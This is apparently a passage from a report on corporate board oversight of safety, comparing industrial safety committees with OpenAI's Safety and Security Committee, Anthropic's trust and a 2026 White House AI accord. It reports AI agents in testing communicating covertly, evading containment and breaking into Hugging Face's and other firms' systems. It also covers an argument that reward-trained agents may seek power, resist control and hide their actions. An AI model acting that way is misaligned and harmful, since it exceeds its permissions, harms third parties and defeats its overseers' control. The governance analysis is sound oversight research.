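In *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, Agrawal and Chadha (2005) compared 159 American companies that had corrected their published earnings in 2000 or 2001 with similar companies that had not. The independence of the board and the audit committee made no difference to the probability of a correction, but companies that had an independent director with financial expertise were less likely to have published wrong figures. This is some of the best evidence that directors need to know the subject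 as well as be independent of management. However, the study doesn't rule out the possibility that careful companies were more willing to appoint an expert.

The type of expertise may matter too. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005) found that share prices rose when companies appointed new audit committee members with accounting experience, but not when the new members had broader financial experience, such as having been a chief executive. This suggests a reason to define safety expertise narrowly, although investors' opinions are not evidence of better accounts.

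Accounting experts on audit committees may be effective partly because they have independent information. An outside auditor checks the accounts they receive, and American law makes the auditor report to the committee. A refinery expert on a safety committee usually has no equivalent, which limits the comparison between the two kinds of committee.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with banking experience, and how often that committee met. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less risk of extreme losses during it.

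Ellul and Yerramilli could see which large banks coped better because the crisis hit all of them at about the same time. Researchers on industrial accidents rarely have that advantage, since an explosion usually affects only one company.

But cautious banks may both take fewer risks and give their risk officers more power. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to allow for this by following banks over time, and found that a higher score was followed by lower risk. Their score also combines a manager's status with a board committee's work, so it can't show how much the committee contributed. The results support giving safety managers enough rank to challenge other executives, but they give weaker support to the idea that a board committee can make up for a lack of that rank.

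### Expertise, committees and reporting lines

Expertise has the best support of the three. Boards with knowledgeable members did better in both the pollution and the accounting studies, though those problems are easier to see than a growing risk of explosion. The results support choosing a director who has worked with the company's main hazard over one whose career only touched on safety.

The evidence for committees is weaker. Some studies link them to lower emissions or better safety, but Murphy's thesis, which tested safety committees, was inconclusive. A committee's duties may explain part of the difference. Ebbevi and colleagues cite a study in which committees with a specific purpose did better than broad sustainability committees. Pirazzi Maffiola (2026) argued in *Sustainability‐Focused or Unfocused CSR Committees* that a committee that also handles audit or risk has less specialist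 knowledge and less time for the subject. This is plausible, and it is a reason not to make a committee with a full agenda responsible for safety.

The evidence on reporting lines comes mainly from banks. None of these studies compared companies whose safety managers report directly to the board with those whose safety managers report only to the chief executive, and none tested an independent monitor like BP's. The argument for direct reporting and independent monitors is based on cases such as Pike River, where the board did not hear about the gas.

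Appointing a safety director is cheap enough that a company doesn't need proof that it works. If a company has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $1.5 billion, roughly the cost of Texas City, a director who reduces that chance by one-twentieth saves an average of $750,000 a year, more than most non-executive directors earn. But regulators should want stronger evidence before they reward a company for having a safety committee, as California does with its wildfire certificates.

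## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

California also relied on a board safety committee in October 2025, when its attorney general and Delaware's agreed not to oppose the restructuring of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Both insisted that OpenAI keep its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt the release of an AI model. None of the committees at BP, Massey, PG&E or Boeing is known to have had such direct power over its company's main product.

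Less than nine months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself.) OpenAI then briefed the committee on its response, but outsiders don't know whether the committee had heard about the warning signs of the previous two months.

### From giving advice to stopping releases

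OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, the same month that several of the company's safety leaders left. Fortune (2024) reported that one of them, Jan Leike, accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favor of "shiny products".

The first version of the committee was weak. OpenAI gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors on the committee, whereas even Massey had kept its chief executive off its safety committee. Five managers also belonged to it, including the heads of security and safety systems, so some members were reviewing their own departments. OpenAI named two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, to provide outside advice, but Joyce was already advising the company on security.

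Altman stepped down from the committee in September 2024, leaving four directors, none of them OpenAI managers. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chairman. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board would oversee model launches and could delay one until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee would also approve OpenAI's safety framework, and it had already reviewed the safety tests of the o1 model. But company leaders would brief it on such tests, so it depended on management for its regular information, as Boeing's committee did.

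### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since its restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had influence over the restructuring because they supervise charities.

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) and the announcement in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set these terms:

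- The committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It oversees safety and security throughout OpenAI "with respect to model development and deployment".
- It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- On these matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
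- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all meetings of its board and board committees.
- The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

Disputes under the California agreement go to a state court in San Francisco, which makes the committee harder to weaken than BP's voluntary arrangements were. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had fought the restructuring, called the result "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal. But Massey's 2008 settlement was also backed by a court, and it did not prevent the explosion.

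The committee's power to halt is explicit only for releases, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Its approval right may also cover dangerous tests, since its remit includes development, but it is hard to be sure because OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that first defined the committee's authority. OpenAI also has not explained which actions it counts as "relating to safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026). If the approval right covers only releases, the committee's remit has a gap like the one in the remit of BP's monitor.

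The public also learns less about this committee's work than about the work of PG&E's committee, whose recommendations appear in quarterly filings. OpenAI must publish only a yearly report on progress toward its mission, and it had not yet published the first one by early September 2026.

### Who sits on which board

The table shows the committee after Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026, assuming that its earlier members all stayed.

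| Member | Background | Role on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor of machine learning | Observer |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Observer |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the website Quora | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of US Cyber Command | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Director |

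An observer can attend meetings and normally read the papers and speak, but cannot vote. Kolter's rights are generous, since he receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, plus anything else it sends them about safety. However, these rights only let him see what the directors see, so if managers leave a problem out of the board papers, he won't read about it either.

Before Christiano's appointment, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, argued in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that this overlap undermines the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors, because most of the Foundation's directors would have to vote to dismiss themselves.

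Three of the committee's five members are also directors of a company that earns its money from releasing models, and D'Angelo's firm is a large OpenAI customer. The rule about considering only the mission is meant to deal with these conflicts of interest, but nobody can check what a director had in mind when voting.

The committee also has relevant expertise. Kolter understands how the models work, and Nakasone ran military cyber operations, which matters when the danger is an AI system that can break into computers.

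### Part-time directors without a known staff

Under the California agreement, the company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore have its own staff if the Foundation's directors wanted it to.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although the Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. All the committee's members are part-time. GPU Nuclear's committee, by contrast, hired seven people soon after it started.

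Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the Foundation, testified in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may not be his whole view of the Foundation's job. Still, the Foundation controls the committee that is supposed to check whether the company ensures safety.

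The coalition behind these criticisms is not neutral. OpenAI had subpoenaed one co-author, Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, during a lawsuit. But he had called Kolter a good choice and said he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee if it could hire staff, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025).

### Two formal requests for delay

When OpenAI restructured, critics doubted that the Foundation ever used its power. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the Foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter could have answered him, but declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever delayed a release, saying its proceedings were confidential.

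Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back.

This is better evidence of a safety committee changing decisions than BP, PG&E or Boeing has made public. It also suggests that the members don't simply accept the first briefing they get. But the public doesn't know which models were involved, what worried the committee, or how long the delays lasted. A delay could be a two-day wait for a missing test result or two months spent fixing a dangerous flaw. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee or that the committee has never asked for anything very costly.

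### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face intrusion

The first signs of trouble came in May 2026, when a team at OpenAI noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with each other. The team did not understand how serious this was. On June 27 a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents in an evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. A week later the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face followed that weekend.

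On July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. It added that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on its new controls and their effects. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers under the committee's oversight.

The committee therefore knew about the attack by July 21 at the latest. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had been told about the earlier failures to contain the agents or had any part in the decision to resume testing.

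If nobody told the committee, it was in the position of Pike River's board, but if it knew and let the tests continue, the closer comparison is Massey. OpenAI could have had a rule that any sign of agents getting around their restrictions must go to the committee within a day. Nobody would expect a part-time director to assess a security alert on the day it arrived, but the rule would have given Kolter and Nakasone two weeks to ask why the evaluation was still running.

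The committee's oversight of the review also has a weakness. OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis but limited it to events from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026). That week included the attack but not the decision of June 27. The committee would have to rely on OpenAI's own report or commission another review to find out whether staff should have stopped the evaluation on June 27.

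Other organizations besides Hugging Face were affected. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story, reported in October that OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying others. The story did not mention what the committee knew about those incidents.

### Astra and the training pauses

The committee faced a harder question with OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, because the model was unusually good at hacking. On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra's cyber abilities "critical" under its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release.

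The framework was not ready for such a model. OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. OpenAI had also planned to update the framework before any model became critical, but Not For Private Gain found that the company classified Astra before doing so. In August, OpenAI had announced that it would revise the framework and introduce new safeguards.

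The committee could have noticed without any technical knowledge that the annual review was months late. OpenAI had said in 2024 that the committee would approve the safety framework. The members may have raised the delay in private, but if they did, the company took a long time to act.

OpenAI released Astra in September. The committee could have prevented the release and evidently did not, but that does not mean it formally cleared the model. Its members may have voted to approve Astra, demanded extra safeguards first, or listened to a briefing and raised no objection. Kolter testified in May, before the release, so the two delays he described do not show which of these happened.

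It is equally unclear whether the committee or management decided on the pauses. In August OpenAI suspended much of its work on Astra until it met stricter security rules. The announcement used phrases such as "we have determined", which could refer to managers, the board or both. Not For Private Gain's review credits the committee with the two delays but attributes the pause to the company. Press reports in late September said that OpenAI had also shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

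Management had strong reasons of its own to slow down, because OpenAI had just had to admit that its agents had attacked another business, and lawmakers and the press were watching. Even if the committee voted for every pause, it would be hard to know whether the company would have acted differently without a committee, as it was at BP and Boeing.

### Paul Christiano

On September 9, 2026, the Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He is the AI industry's closest counterpart to the refinery expert the CSB asked BP to appoint.

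Christiano works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgments of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later tested advanced models for the US government. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* that he was joining the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, but according to the Foundation he is only a non-voting observer at the company.

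He gave his reasons the same day. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent over three years. He called these figures subjective. His argument has two main steps:

1. AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people. OpenAI has predicted that this could happen within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Better systems would then do more and better research, and progress might become extremely fast.
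2. Companies train agents to earn as much reward as they can. An agent trained this way might seek power, resist human control and hide what it has done, if that earns more reward. Christiano thinks that recent incidents show this danger is more than theoretical.

He does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could lower the risk considerably by improving its safeguards, slowing development where necessary and sharing evidence.

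Few new directors publicly say that their company is not doing enough about its main hazard. Christiano's specialty is also much closer to his company's main hazard than oceanography, the specialty of Exxon director John Steele, was to Exxon's. He would meet the CSB's criteria for BP's expert if they were adapted to AI.

The appointment also seems to satisfy one of the states' conditions about seven weeks early. The Foundation needed a second director who was not on the company's board by late October 2026. Days before the appointment, Not For Private Gain had criticized OpenAI for not naming one.

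One reasonable objection to choosing Christiano is that he may share some of OpenAI's assumptions, since he spent four years there and helped develop a training method that the industry relies on. His public doubts about how companies train agents make this less of a worry. A more practical problem is that a part-time director without staff can't watch hundreds of researchers. His reputation might also reassure people about OpenAI even if he changes nothing. He seems to have anticipated this, because he wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and he asked people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". To be judged this way, the committee would have to publish much more about its work.

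His government job creates a conflict too. According to the Foundation's announcement, he is still a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency that evaluates AI models. He will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and anything else related to OpenAI, which should keep him from judging OpenAI's or its competitors' models for the government. But evaluating models was a large part of his work at the agency, so the government loses some of the expertise that OpenAI gains.

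### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

Three weeks after Christiano joined, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped lead a program on making the case that models are safe.

OpenAI said Korbak, Wang and Balesni had mishandled sensitive information. The three published their reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on October 8 as a letter to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies. They denied leaking a story about Astra to the press and wrote that they had followed the company's norms at the time. They also said their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak openly.

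Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, without details and not in writing, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. Wang said she was fired over her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove. The letter adds that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

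OpenAI disputes this version. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It has not publicly described the violations. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

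The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. Employers have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, and a company that handles dangerous technology has to protect its secrets. But the researchers can answer only the accusations they have heard, and OpenAI says there are others.

The dispute matters to the committee whoever is right. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would have regular contact with the company's safety and security teams, which gives it a source of information besides senior managers. Safety staff who fear for their jobs may be more careful about what they tell directors, and Massey's miners had a similar reason for caution. Kolter's committee could read the investigation file, talk to the three researchers and their former colleagues without managers present, and publish a short conclusion that leaves out private details.

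The committee is not known to have replied publicly to the letter by December 2026, though it may have looked into the matter privately. The public answers came from OpenAI's management, which had made the decision challenged in the letter.

In their letter, the researchers had asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. OpenAI's research leaders agreed that monitoring was important and said they were finalizing contracts with assessors. On November 16, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissals to end its work with METR, but it did not.

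The arrangement includes protocols for discussions with employees and for resolving disputes. If the assessors can also report their findings directly to the SSC, its members, like GPU Nuclear's directors, will have a source of information inside the company that does not depend on management.

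## Other AI developers and the September 2026 White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has adopted for AI.) Each company promised, among other things, that independent directors would oversee the safety of its most advanced models. OpenAI had a board safety committee for more than two years before the White House asked other AI companies for one.

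The new committees may be much weaker than OpenAI's, which can stop a release. The accord does not give directors that power or require any of them to understand AI.

### The four layers

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
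2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. A committee of directors oversees all of this and makes sure that the company deals with what the others find.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarizes the fourth layer as "an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee and receive reports" from the internal teams and the auditors.

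Suppose an AI agent finds a way onto the internet during a test. The controls should detect it, and the internal team should find out how the agent got through and have someone close the gap. The auditor would then test the repair independently. Because the committee hears from both, it could notice if the team reported that a repair worked and the auditor found that it didn't.

The accord's terms are better than what most of the boards in the earlier cases had. Boeing's committee had no independent monitor, and BP's monitor looked only at American refineries. But the accord might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it sets no deadline for telling directors about early warnings. A committee could meet all the terms and still hear about a warning months later.

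### What the accord leaves out

The accord omits several things that mattered at other companies:

- **Expertise.** Committee members have to be independent but don't have to know anything about AI or computer security.
- **Staff.** Directors receive reports but, unlike GPU Nuclear's committee, get nobody of their own to check them.
- **Power to stop a release.** The committee is supposed to make sure that managers fix problems, but it has no veto if they want to release the model first.
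- **Publication.** The public doesn't have to see the auditor's reports or the committee's conclusions.
- **Penalties.** A company that ignores the accord breaks no law.

*Trump's AI Accord*, in the National Law Review, adds that no federal agency supervises compliance. By contrast, a California utility can't get its wildfire certificate unless its board has a safety committee.

The accord also doesn't define what makes an auditor independent. In *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, Desai (2026) warns that a firm could help design a company's controls and then evaluate them, or agree to examine so little that customers misread a favorable report. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter standards, but she is right, as the narrow remit of BP's monitor showed.

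Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture shows how hard independence is to arrange. According to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI. The evaluators will work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. They should therefore see much more than someone who visited once a year, but with that much at stake in a joint project, Accenture has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic has indicated that pooled industry money or a government-backed scheme may eventually pay for this work.

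The federal government's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026) and met the signatories on December 3 to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by December 31. Each "will aim to" have its board committee meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance with the accord.

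The companies have until the same day to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls, so at its first meeting a committee may have new standards and an auditor who started a month before. Directors will be able to confirm that the company has hired people and written procedures, but they will have little basis for judging whether the procedures work.

### Supporters and critics

Most of the accord's prominent supporters make money from AI. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who called the accord "a start", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who saw "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Nvidia sells chips to other AI developers and would lose sales if safety checks slowed them down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more cautious, saying that the risks were very real and that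 ways of dealing with them were still under discussion.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and opposes new federal legislation. The signatories would also rather write their own rules than have Congress impose stricter ones. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to the signatories as "police yourselves".

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions about online content, offered gentler criticism. The title of its *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) suggests that the board favors outside oversight of AI but worries about how to design it. The board may also hope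 to take part in that oversight.

The strongest argument for a voluntary accord is speed. Congress is deadlocked, while a board can appoint a committee at its next meeting. National Law Review also reasonably argues that detailed technical rules would soon be out of date, whereas a requirement for independent testing would not. The accord allows for legislation later, but for now it covers only companies that chose to sign. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

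Signing may also carry a legal risk. The companies promised to meet regularly to set common safety standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow the technology down. If their lawyers are nervous, the companies may keep the common standards vague.

### The signatories' boards

By early December 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly known to have a board committee specifically for AI safety.

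| Company | Board body for AI safety | Members | Technical background | Change since the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Two AI researchers and a former head of US Cyber Command | None known |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | Vas Narasimhan, Chris Liddell | Narasimhan is a physician; neither is an AI researcher | Appears in an October filing; start date unclear |
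| Google | None known; its parent, Alphabet, agreed in 2025 to set up a general risk and compliance committee | None named for AI safety | – | None known |
| Meta | None known; a separate committee covers privacy | None named for AI safety | – | None known |
| Nvidia | None known | None named for AI safety | – | None known |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | None known | None named for AI safety | – | None known |

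The four companies without a known committee still had almost two months before the January date. They may also give the job to a committee that already handles accounts or general risk, which would have less time for AI.

The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names the members of Anthropic's committee. Narasimhan is chief executive of Novartis, one of the world's largest drug companies, so he is used to deciding whether a product is safe enough when the evidence is incomplete. Liddell is a former White House official and former chief financial officer of Microsoft. Both can ask good questions, but neither is likely to spot a badly designed test of an AI model by himself, and Narasimhan also has a full-time job running Novartis.

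The accord calls for a committee of the company's own board, but OpenAI's committee belongs to the Foundation, and the committee's chairman may not be a director of the company. If OpenAI sets up a second committee to comply, managers could end up reporting the same danger to two groups of directors with different powers. It would be simpler for the task force to accept the existing committee.

Directors are also less independent where one person or a few people can choose them. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes. Google's founders have long held about half of Alphabet's, and SpaceX's recent sale of shares to the public concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. A director who blocks a major release at one of these companies may have to consider who will decide her re-election, and the accord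 doesn't protect her.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has given an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the trust is supposed to have five trustees from outside the company who know about subjects such as public policy, national security or AI safety. They should have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust's current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health.

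The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can replace directors who won't stand up to him. This power is aimed at the problem Massey had when its shareholders re-elected three members of its safety committee six weeks after the Upper Big Branch explosion. Trustees with no money in the company would have had less reason to keep them.

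Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose and the interests of people affected by its work alongside shareholders' profits. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public offering, the company warns investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or give up opportunities. A shareholder would therefore find it hard to complain later that directors had put safety before profit.

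The trust has two main weaknesses. Trustees can punish directors for ignoring a warning only if they learn of it, and choosing directors doesn't by itself give them that information. The seven founders also have, through a company they control, 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

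Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors because the trust controls the board. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. So an arrangement meant to make the board more independent of management has also let a manager help choose directors.

Anthropic's trust is not known to have removed a director or forced a decision on safety. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission during tests. There is no public record of what the trustees and the safety committee knew about these cases beforehand.

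### What European and Californian rules ask of boards

The European Union asks for more than the accord on some points. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Under the chapter for the most advanced models, a company should assign oversight of severe risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body. The executive who monitors those risks should not also run research or product development. The company should also give those responsible for managing the risks enough people, money, information and computing power.

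That addresses resources, which the accord doesn't mention, though the code doesn't require AI experts on the board either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the AI Act, but it can show its compliance in another way.

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, but it doesn't require a board safety committee. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Most important for directors, a large developer must let employees who work on the most serious risks report dangers anonymously inside the company, and it must share these reports and its responses with directors and officers at least once a quarter.

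A rule like this could have helped at Pike River, where workers recorded explosive gas for weeks and the chairman said he never knew. But it covers only staff whose job is to deal with serious AI risks. Boeing's ombudsperson program had a similar limit, which excluded the mechanics who worked on the door plug. An engineer who sees AI agents misbehaving may not qualify if safety isn't her job. Reports are also quarterly, so a concern could wait as long as three months.

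Parts of the accord may still become law. Crowell & Moring notes that Illinois requires safety audits, that California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and that a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, covers both corporate governance and outside evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's own June 2026 proposal for federal rules based on SB 53 and similar state laws. A single federal standard would be cheaper for OpenAI than many different ones, though that is not a reason to reject the proposal.

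### Facebook's privacy committee

Meta already had experience with a board committee required by a regulator. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission accused the company, then called Facebook, of deceiving users about their control over personal data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and create an independent privacy committee on its board.

The settlement was much more specific than the accord. Independent directors had to nominate the committee's members, and Zuckerberg couldn't remove a member by himself. The committee approved the compliance officers who ran the privacy program, and only the committee could remove them. An outside assessor, whom the FTC had to approve, reported to the committee every quarter. Zuckerberg also had to certify that the company was complying, and he risked personal penalties if he lied.

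In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken its promises. According to the agency, the assessor had found many gaps in the company's privacy program that posed substantial risks to the public. The FTC also accused the company of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app, and of letting some outside developers access user data for longer than it had said it would. Meta called the action a political stunt and challenged it in court.

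These were allegations, and much of the conduct involving children and developers took place before the committee started work in 2020. The gaps in the privacy program are more relevant, because finding them was the assessor's job. Either the committee had not gotten managers to close the gaps in time, or the program was still too new to be fairly judged. The FTC could act on the assessor's findings, but if an auditor hired under the accord finds similar gaps at an AI developer, the developer doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company.

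### Where AI development differs from a refinery

Refineries count large leaks as Tier 1 process safety events under a common rule. Directors of an AI developer have no comparable measure, because AI developers have no shared definition of a serious failure that harmed nobody. One company may report that an agent escaped from a test, while another treats the same kind of event as a software bug.

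This could change fairly quickly, since refineries had no such standard before Texas City either. SB 53 already requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, though some of its categories apply only after death or injury. The accord's signatories could start with a less serious event, such as a model getting into a computer system without authorization, and grade it by how far the model got. Directors would also need to know how many tests were run. If agents escaped in 4 of 10,000 tests one year and 6 of 100,000 the next, the count would rise by half but the rate would fall by 85 percent.

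An AI model can also cause harm before release, during training or while only the developer's staff are using it, whereas a chemical plant can do little harm before anyone puts chemicals in it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. A committee that reviews models just before release would be too late to prevent such harm.

Industrial companies, like AI developers, have dangerous stages that customers never see. The Texas City explosion happened during a restart after maintenance. A refinery needs special checks before a restart, and an AI developer could require approval before it gives a new model internet access or lets many agents work together for days. Directors couldn't approve every test, but they could decide which ones need a senior safety manager's signature and ask for a list of exceptions.

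AI systems also change much faster than industrial plants. A distillation tower may stand for decades, so a monitor's report on it is still useful a year later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reportedly shelved the release of a successor later that month. An annual audit could describe a model that the company no longer uses.

The remedy is to tie reports to events instead of the calendar. For example, a committee could require a new assessment whenever a model passes a set level of hacking ability or gets around a safeguard. Evaluators who work inside the company can keep up better than visitors. Some of the most important facts about a developer also outlast any model, such as who can stop a test and whether managers leave the same audit finding open for months. Boeing's auditors kept finding missing records while the planes hardly changed, so slower-changing technology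 doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes the problem.

Few people both understand advanced AI models well and have no ties to the companies that build them. Many experts have worked for a developer, own shares in one, or depend on one for research access. If a board rules them all out, it may be left with directors who can't judge what managers tell them.

Refining has a milder version of this problem. BP's monitor had spent his career at another oil company, and that was a large part of his value. Past employment seems less worrying than financial ties or the hope of future work, which a company can deal with by requiring directors to sell their shares in AI developers and turn down consulting fees. Suboleski's paid work for Massey is an example of what to avoid. University researchers and former government testers are other candidates. People from computer security or nuclear power could also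 judge much of how a developer controls its systems without knowing how to train one. A committee with its own staff could hire people with the missing expertise, which is another reason to regret that the accord doesn't provide for staff.
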